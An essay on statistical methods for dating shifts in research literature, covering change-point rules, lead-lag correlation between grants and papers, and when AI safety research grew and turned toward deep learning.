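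Change-point models work much better on monthly data because they compare all the months before a break with all the months after it. The stat.ML series had 212 months with an average of 323 abstracts each. Quarterly bins are a reasonable compromise for a smaller record, such as Alignment Forum posts on agent foundations, and a date that holds for both quarterly and yearly bins is more believable. Conference papers come out in a few large batches a year, so monthly bins would mostly show the conference calendar.

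### Abrupt and smooth growth in 80,814 papers

A single date describes an abrupt shift much better than a gradual one. Khanbayov and Kurban looked for both kinds in 80,814 papers published between 2017 and 2025 at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, ACL's main conference and the computer vision conference CVPR. They used keywords to assign topics and counted the papers on each topic every year.

Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model", but there were 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step, went from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. These jumps have been called "topical phase transitions". By contrast, papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, rose every year without a sudden jump, from about 138 in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025.

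These counts partly reflect the growth of the five conferences, which published 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025. Reinforcement learning's share of papers rose only from 5.6% to 6.1% over that period, so nearly all of the smooth growth in its count came from the conferences getting larger. Diffusion models' share rose from 1.5% in 2022 to 11.8% in 2024, then fell to 10.6% in 2025 while their count was still rising. Language models surged in share as well as in count, from under 4% of papers in 2022 to almost 19% in 2025.

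Khanbayov and Kurban then tested whether a surge can be predicted. Their early-warning rule flags a topic that meets four conditions:

- It first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- Its count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers that year.

They applied the rule to 223 topics as of 2022 and checked which "exploded", meaning the yearly count at least tripled from its 2022 level by 2025.

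| | Exploded | Did not explode |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

Of the 71 topics the rule flagged, 27% exploded (its precision), compared with 13.5% of all 223 topics. It flagged 19 of the 30 topics that exploded, or 63% (its recall). With only 71 flagged topics, the precision could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 38%. The rule does better than guessing, but nearly three out of four of its warnings were false, many of them for topics such as federated learning, which grew fast up to 2022 and then slowed. The first condition excludes older topics, so the rule also misses old subjects that become popular, such as interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold.

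The test was probably also easier than it looks. Khanbayov and Kurban fixed the thresholds using data up to 2021, but they chose the four conditions after studying five past surges, including language models and diffusion models, which rose mostly during the test period. They also say that measuring growth relative to 2022 removes the effect of the field's overall growth, but it doesn't. The conferences published 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic could triple its paper count with only about a 32% increase in its share of papers.

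The rule flags 126 topics when applied to 2025. If its precision stayed the same, about 34 of them would explode. One of the strongest candidates is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. It went from 27 papers in 2024 to 100 in 2025, and Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that it could reach 300–500 a year by 2027.

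## Measuring the lag between records and explaining why they disagree

An analyst who has dated a shift in two records can subtract one date from the other to get the lag, but the uncertainties in the two dates add up. If the shift began in 2017 or 2018 on a forum and in 2022 or 2023 at conferences, the lag could be anywhere from four to six years. The analyst can also estimate the lag without dating the shift, by finding the delay at which the two full series match best.

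### Sliding one series along another

Shi, Nallapati and colleagues, in *Who Leads Whom* (2010), used this method to find out whether grants or papers came first in computer science. They had the abstracts of about 471,000 papers, mostly from academic journals, and about 17,000 grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), covering 1991 to 2008. The method has five steps:

1. Learn the topics from both collections together. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical model that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each document as a mixture of those groups. Learning from both collections at once means that a topic has the same definition in each.
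2. Calculate each topic's yearly share in each collection. An abstract that is 60% about security and 40% about networks adds 0.6 to one topic and 0.4 to the other. The topic's total, divided by the number of abstracts that year, is its share.
3. Standardise each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A topic that takes up 1% of papers and 3% of grants can then be compared by the shape of its rise and fall.
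4. Shift the paper series by some number of years, multiply the two values for each year and add up the products.
5. Repeat this for other shifts and take the one with the highest total as the lag.

For a shift of τ years, the total is

score(τ) = Σ papers(*y* + τ) × grants(*y*)

where the sum covers every year *y* for which both values exist. A positive τ means that papers followed grants, and a negative one means that papers came first.

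Grants led papers in 67 of the 150 topics, papers led grants in 49, and the two moved at about the same pace in 34. In neural networks, grants came three years before papers. Papers came two years before grants in security and cryptography, and three years before in human–computer interaction. Mobile networks and data structures had no lag.

The split between 49 and 67 is weak evidence that grants generally lead. If each of the 116 topics with a lag had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time. Computer scientists often present work at a conference before a journal publishes it, so grants that lead journal papers might not lead conference papers.

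The method also produces a highest-scoring shift when no sensible lag exists. For kernel machines, a family of machine learning methods, the share of papers rose while the share of grants fell, so it would be odd to call that shift a lag.

### Why rising series match at almost any shift

The method works best for topics that rise and fall, because it can line up the peaks. A topic that only rises provides much less information about the lag. Suppose a topic's share of grants rises in a straight line for 18 years, and its share of papers follows the same line three years later. After standardising, the two series are identical, so the best shift is zero even though the real lag is three years.

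The formula makes this worse because it adds up fewer years at longer shifts, which favours short lags. For two identical straight lines over 18 years, the score is 18 at a shift of zero and about 9.1 at a shift of three. Some of the 34 topics with no lag may therefore have had steady trends. Recalculating the correlation from only the overlapping years avoids this bias, but the correlation between two straight lines is then 1 at every shift, so it can't identify the lag.

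The usual way to remove a steady trend is differencing, which replaces each year's share with its change from the year before. The differenced series shows when growth sped up or slowed down. In an invented example, papers follow grants by exactly two years.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of grants (%) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
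| Share of papers (%) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 16 |

The next table gives the correlation at each shift, calculated from the overlapping years.

| Years by which papers follow grants | Correlation of shares | Correlation of yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.94 | −0.25 |
| −1 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.97 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 0.97 | −0.32 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.47 |

The shares correlate at 0.94 or higher at every lag, even those that assume papers come first, so a little noise in the data could easily change which lag has the highest correlation. The yearly changes in the shares clearly indicate a lag of two years.

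Differencing doubles the error variance if the chance errors in each year's share are independent and equally large. For a small subject, the yearly changes may be mostly noise. It is a good idea to calculate the lag from both the shares and the changes, and to trust it only if the changes support it.

The analyst should also publish the correlation at every shift tested, as in the table, instead of only the best shift. A sharp peak in the curve is decent evidence of a lag, while a flat curve means that the analyst can't tell one lag from another using these data.

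Eighteen yearly points are also very few. Half a million abstracts make each year's share more precise but don't add years. Two unrelated series of 18 points with no trend will have a correlation above 0.47 or below −0.47 about 5% of the time. If the analyst tries 11 shifts, from five years back to five years forward, the chance that at least one passes its own 5% test is about 43%, assuming the tests are independent. A yearly series on AI alignment from 2014 to 2026 would have only 13 points, and a three-year shift would leave ten.

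The analyst can use simulation to test whether the method can find the right lag in such a short series. The analyst copies the real grant series, delays the copy by two years, adds as much random noise as the real paper series seems to have, and runs the method on the pair. The analyst repeats this a thousand times with fresh noise, and the method's success rate is the fraction of runs that return two years. If that rate is 30%, finding a two-year lag in the real data is weak evidence that the true lag is two years.

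Another check is to pair the grants for each of 150 topics with the papers on every other topic, which gives 22,350 pairs that mostly have no reason to match. If many of them correlate as strongly as the same-topic pairs, the same-topic correlations probably reflect trends shared across topics.

Even a well-measured lag isn't evidence that one series caused the other. A new technique may prompt both proposals and papers, with the proposals appearing sooner because they are quicker to write. The more demanding Granger test checks whether the past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past provides. Zhu, Lu and colleagues write in *Jointly Dynamic Topic Model for Recognition of Lead-lag Relationship* (2021) that neither this test nor lagged correlation can fully identify causation.

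### Tests on known lags and later studies

Shi and colleagues planned to test their method on collections whose order was already known, such as journal articles and conference papers. *LeadLag LDA*, a later paper, reports such a test for a different method, which matches documents that use similar words. That method recovered the generally accepted order for journal articles and conference papers from the ACM, a computing society.

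Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Exploring Topical Lead-Lag across Corpora*, extended the matching method. For each document, their software finds the most similar documents in the other collection and averages the differences in date, giving more weight to closer matches. They tested it on the 432 pairs of NSF proposals and papers for which two experts agreed on which came first. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 for papers on visualisation and 0.84 for data mining, compared with 0.70 and 0.72 for a simpler version. But the proposals and many of the papers came from NSF project pages, so the pairs were probably easier to match than documents from two collections gathered separately.

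This approach can also give a separate lag for each year. Liu and colleagues applied it to 10,125 paper abstracts and 1,968 NSF proposals from 2000 to 2009. In visual analytics, which combines data analysis with interactive graphics, papers led grants from 2006, and grants led papers after 2008. An expert in the subject explained that researchers had set out an agenda in 2005 and held their first conference in 2006, while most of the early money came from the Department of Homeland Security, and that the NSF started its own programme in 2008.

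A single lag for the whole decade would have hidden this reversal. Papers also led early on partly because the collection left out the department that paid for most of the work. Similarly, if AI safety work were compared with Open Philanthropy's grants alone, work that companies paid for would seem to come before its funding or to have none.

Zhu and colleagues compared 12,348 papers from ten leading statistics journals with 12,903 Chinese master's theses, both from 2005 to 2019. For example, the words "sparse" and "dimensional" became more frequent in the theses almost three years after they did in the journals. They also built a topic model that allows for such a delay and tested it on artificial text with lags of one, three and five periods. When the two collections shared a third of their topics, the model predicted unseen words in the later collection 9%, 16% and 23% better, respectively,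 than models fitted to each collection separately. When they shared no topics, it did 1–2% worse. The model takes the lag as an input, so this experiment shows that knowing the right lag helps, but it doesn't show that the model can find an unknown one.

In *A Lead-Lag Analysis of the Topic Evolution Patterns for Preprints and Publications*, Hu, Dong and colleagues found that astrophysics topics lost popularity much earlier in journals than on arXiv, and stayed popular for less time. They fitted curves to 50 topics, using 117,913 preprints and 166,191 journal articles from 1992 to 2011. One would expect topics to rise and fall on arXiv first, because peer review takes time, between three months and a year and a half by their account.

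This probably reflects arXiv's growth more than astrophysicists' interests. Hu and colleagues measured popularity by the number of papers, and arXiv began accepting astrophysics only in April 1992. As more astronomers posted preprints, the count for nearly every topic would keep rising, even after interest had peaked. Comparing each topic's share of papers would be fairer.

Medeiros and colleagues compared topic shares in economics journals with citations to the Nobel-winning work behind each topic. They tried every lag from ten years back to ten years forward and published the full correlation curves, which is good practice. The curves show that some of the best lags mean little because they barely improve on no lag. For financial intermediation and Ben Bernanke's work, the best lag was one year, with a correlation of 0.947 compared with 0.944 at zero. For field experiments, it was two years,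 and the correlations were 0.591 and 0.590.

All seven topics had significant upward trends, and Medeiros and colleagues correlated yearly levels instead of yearly changes. Two of the nine best lags were ten years, the longest they tried, which usually means the curve has no clear peak within the range. One of these has a correlation of −0.64, below the −0.46 at zero lag, so it breaks their rule of choosing the lag with the highest correlation. The most convincing lead is for work on political institutions, where the correlation rises from 0.21 at zero lag to 0.59 at nine years. Even that should be checked using yearly changes.

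### Five dates for the growth of AI safety

The published dates for the rise of AI safety research run from 2015 to 2024.

| Source | Date of the rise | What it covers | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | 2015 | Papers in bibliographic databases, on subjects from ethics to robustness | Count |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 2016 | 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers | Count |
| Kirchner and colleagues | 2017 | Alignment Forum posts and alignment papers on arXiv | Count |
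| LessWrong team | April 2022 | LessWrong posts tagged AI | Monthly count, with share |
| 2026 study of three machine learning conferences | 2023 or 2024 | Accepted papers | Share |

Most of the disagreement must come from whom the studies cover and what they measure. If record delay explained the differences, the forums would come first, then arXiv, then the peer-reviewed literature, but the two reviews of mainly published literature have the earliest dates.

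The gap between 2015 and 2016 may not be real, because if the count was flat until 2015 and higher in 2016, one writer could date the growth from 2015 and another from 2016. The two reviews also searched for different things. Juric and colleagues included AI ethics, which had grown steadily since 2003 and faster since 2010, and AI policy, which had hardly any papers until 2018. Interpretability contributed most of the growth. Their overall date therefore combines several rises that happened years apart.

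Neither review adjusts for the size of AI research. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. That is about 26% growth a year, though the true rate is a little lower because one of the five, IJCAI, did not meet in 2014. At 26% a year, a subject with a constant share of papers doubles its number of papers every three years.

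The 2017 date concerns a different group of people. The reviews cover engineers and computer scientists who publish on robustness, explanation and safe control, many of whom have no connection with the alignment community. Kirchner and colleagues covered that community, whose output rose from fewer than 20 articles a year on either platform to more than 400 in 2022. This twentyfold rise in five years works out to about 82% a year, far faster than AI as a whole. The opening of the Alignment Forum in 2018 explains some of the growth.

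LessWrong's date is later because the site already had plenty of AI posts before the surge. The team had noticed AI crowding out other subjects on the front page and wasn't looking for when AI research began to grow. A rule that dates the start of growth would probably give an earlier year from the same records.

The conference study gives later dates still, and here record delay could explain some of the gap. If researchers began new projects in the spring of 2022, peer review could push their papers into 2023. But the choice of measure matters more. The study found nine safety papers in 2019, 26 in 2020 and 31 in 2021. By the looser standard used in the reviews, safety research would have been growing since 2020. The study's dates of 2023 and 2024 come from stricter rules: a share above 1% and the largest proportional rise.

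### Evidence on the turn to deep learning

All five dates describe the growth of AI safety research. They don't show when it turned from agent foundations to deep learning, because a field can grow without changing its subject. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh suggest that deep learning caused some of the growth they found, but their review covers little agent foundations work.

The right evidence would be the yearly share of each kind of alignment research. The cluster shares that Kirchner and colleagues plotted come closest, but gaps in their arXiv collection distort the years after 2019, and there are too few articles from before 2018 to give reliable shares. With 20 articles in a year, a cluster that accounts for half of the work could easily show up as anything from about 30% to 70% of them. If the turn began in 2016 or 2017, their data could hardly have shown it.

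Research agendas are a better guide to those years because a single dated document can show what a group planned to work on. MIRI's agenda of late 2014 was about agent foundations. Juric and colleagues cite two broader agendas. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark published *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* in December 2015. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and four others, came out in mid-2016 and covered problems in machine learning systems, such as reward hacking and safe exploration (learning by trial and error without catastrophic mistakes). MIRI announced its own machine learning agenda in May 2016.

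The two machine learning agendas that appeared within about three months of each other aren't independent evidence of a turning point. In its announcement, MIRI acknowledged Paul Christiano, Amodei and Olah, who all co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. Agendas also record plans, and MIRI soon scaled its own plan back. The two agendas make 2016 a reasonable earliest date for the turn, but an analyst still has to check whether the work followed.

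In mid-2018 the Alignment Forum's organisers gave it a broader scope than MIRI's old forum, so the turn had probably started by then. I provisionally date its start to between 2016 and 2018.

At least one LessWrong user thought the turn was still incomplete years later. In a reply to *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*, the user, who had been on the site since the beginning, wrote that a significant and mostly unresolved disconnect remained between the alignment community and mainstream deep learning researchers, though he thought the trend was promising. One user's impression is weak evidence, but a shift that began in 2016–18 was not necessarily over by then.

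### Choosing the starting milestone

People often describe a shift by how long the field took to respond to a technical advance, but that length depends on which advance they choose. They could count from 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won an image recognition contest, which persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning. They could also count from 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, or from 2020, when OpenAI introduced the large language model GPT-3.

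| Onset of the shift | From AlexNet (2012) | From AlphaGo (2016) | From GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4 years after | Same year | 4 years before |
| 2017 | 5 years after | 1 year after | 3 years before |
| 2018 | 6 years after | 2 years after | 2 years before |

The same data can support different conclusions about lag, depending on the starting event. With an onset of 2017, alignment researchers appear slow to notice deep learning when measured from AlexNet (2012), quick to respond when measured from AlphaGo (2016), and to have seen it coming when measured from GPT-3 (2020).

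Dating events only by year also makes short lags imprecise. AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in March 2016, so a shift that began in 2017 came between 10 and 21 months later. A milestone can have more than one date. AlphaGo had already beaten a professional player, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and DeepMind announced this in January 2016.

The analyst should choose the milestone before dating the shift and give a reason that doesn't depend on the result. One good reason is that researchers named the milestone when explaining why they were changing direction. In its 2016 announcement, MIRI cited recent progress in deep learning, which is too general to single out one system. An analyst could count how often each system appears in posts and papers from the years around the onset. If no system stands out, giving the lag from several milestones is better than picking one.

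A negative lag rules out an event as the cause of a shift's onset. A shift that began in 2017 can't have started because of GPT-3, although GPT-3 may have sped it up. A positive lag is much weaker evidence that an event caused a shift, because deep learning produced a well-known result every year or two throughout this period. Nearly any onset would come soon after one of them.

### Reporting a date or a lag

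A useful report of a date has four parts: a range of years, the rule that produced it, the denominator, and a table showing how the date changes when the analyst makes other reasonable choices. The conference study has enough published data for an example:

AI safety papers first made up more than 1% of accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2022 or 2023. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts.

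The sensitivity table starts from that rule and changes one choice at a time.

| Choice | Date |
|---|---|
| First year above 1% of accepted papers at the three conferences | 2023 |
| Threshold of 0.5% | 2020 |
| Threshold of 5% | 2025 |
| Largest proportional rise instead of a threshold | 2024 |
| The model missed a fifth of the safety papers every year | 2022 |
| Denominator also includes AAAI, a general AI conference, with no safety papers there | 2023 |
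| Denominator also includes AAAI and ACL, with no safety papers at either | 2023 |

The last two rows use yearly totals from *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers ten conferences. AAAI accepted 1,720 papers in 2023 and ACL accepted 1,072. The rows make the deliberately extreme assumption that none of these papers were about safety. Adding AAAI then lowers safety's share that year from 1.5% to 1.2%, and adding both lowers it to 1.1%, still above the threshold. The date would move earlier, to 2022, if at least 16 of AAAI's 1,369 papers from 2022 were about safety, which is quite possible.

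The table shows that adding conferences with no safety papers doesn't change the date, but changing the threshold can move it by five years. A reader who prefers another threshold can look up its date there without redoing the analysis.

A report of a lag should likewise give a range and state what each series measures, for example a count of alignment posts and a share of machine learning papers. It should also state the period each data point covers, because a lag of "one year" between two yearly series could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly two years.

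The denominator for the turn from agent foundations to deep learning should be all alignment research from the forums and arXiv, with duplicates removed. The sensitivity table would need rows for whether MIRI's 2016 agenda counts as deep learning, whether both of Kirchner and colleagues' applied clusters do, and whether the posts imported from MIRI's old forum are included. It should also have a row that leaves out the most prolific theorists.
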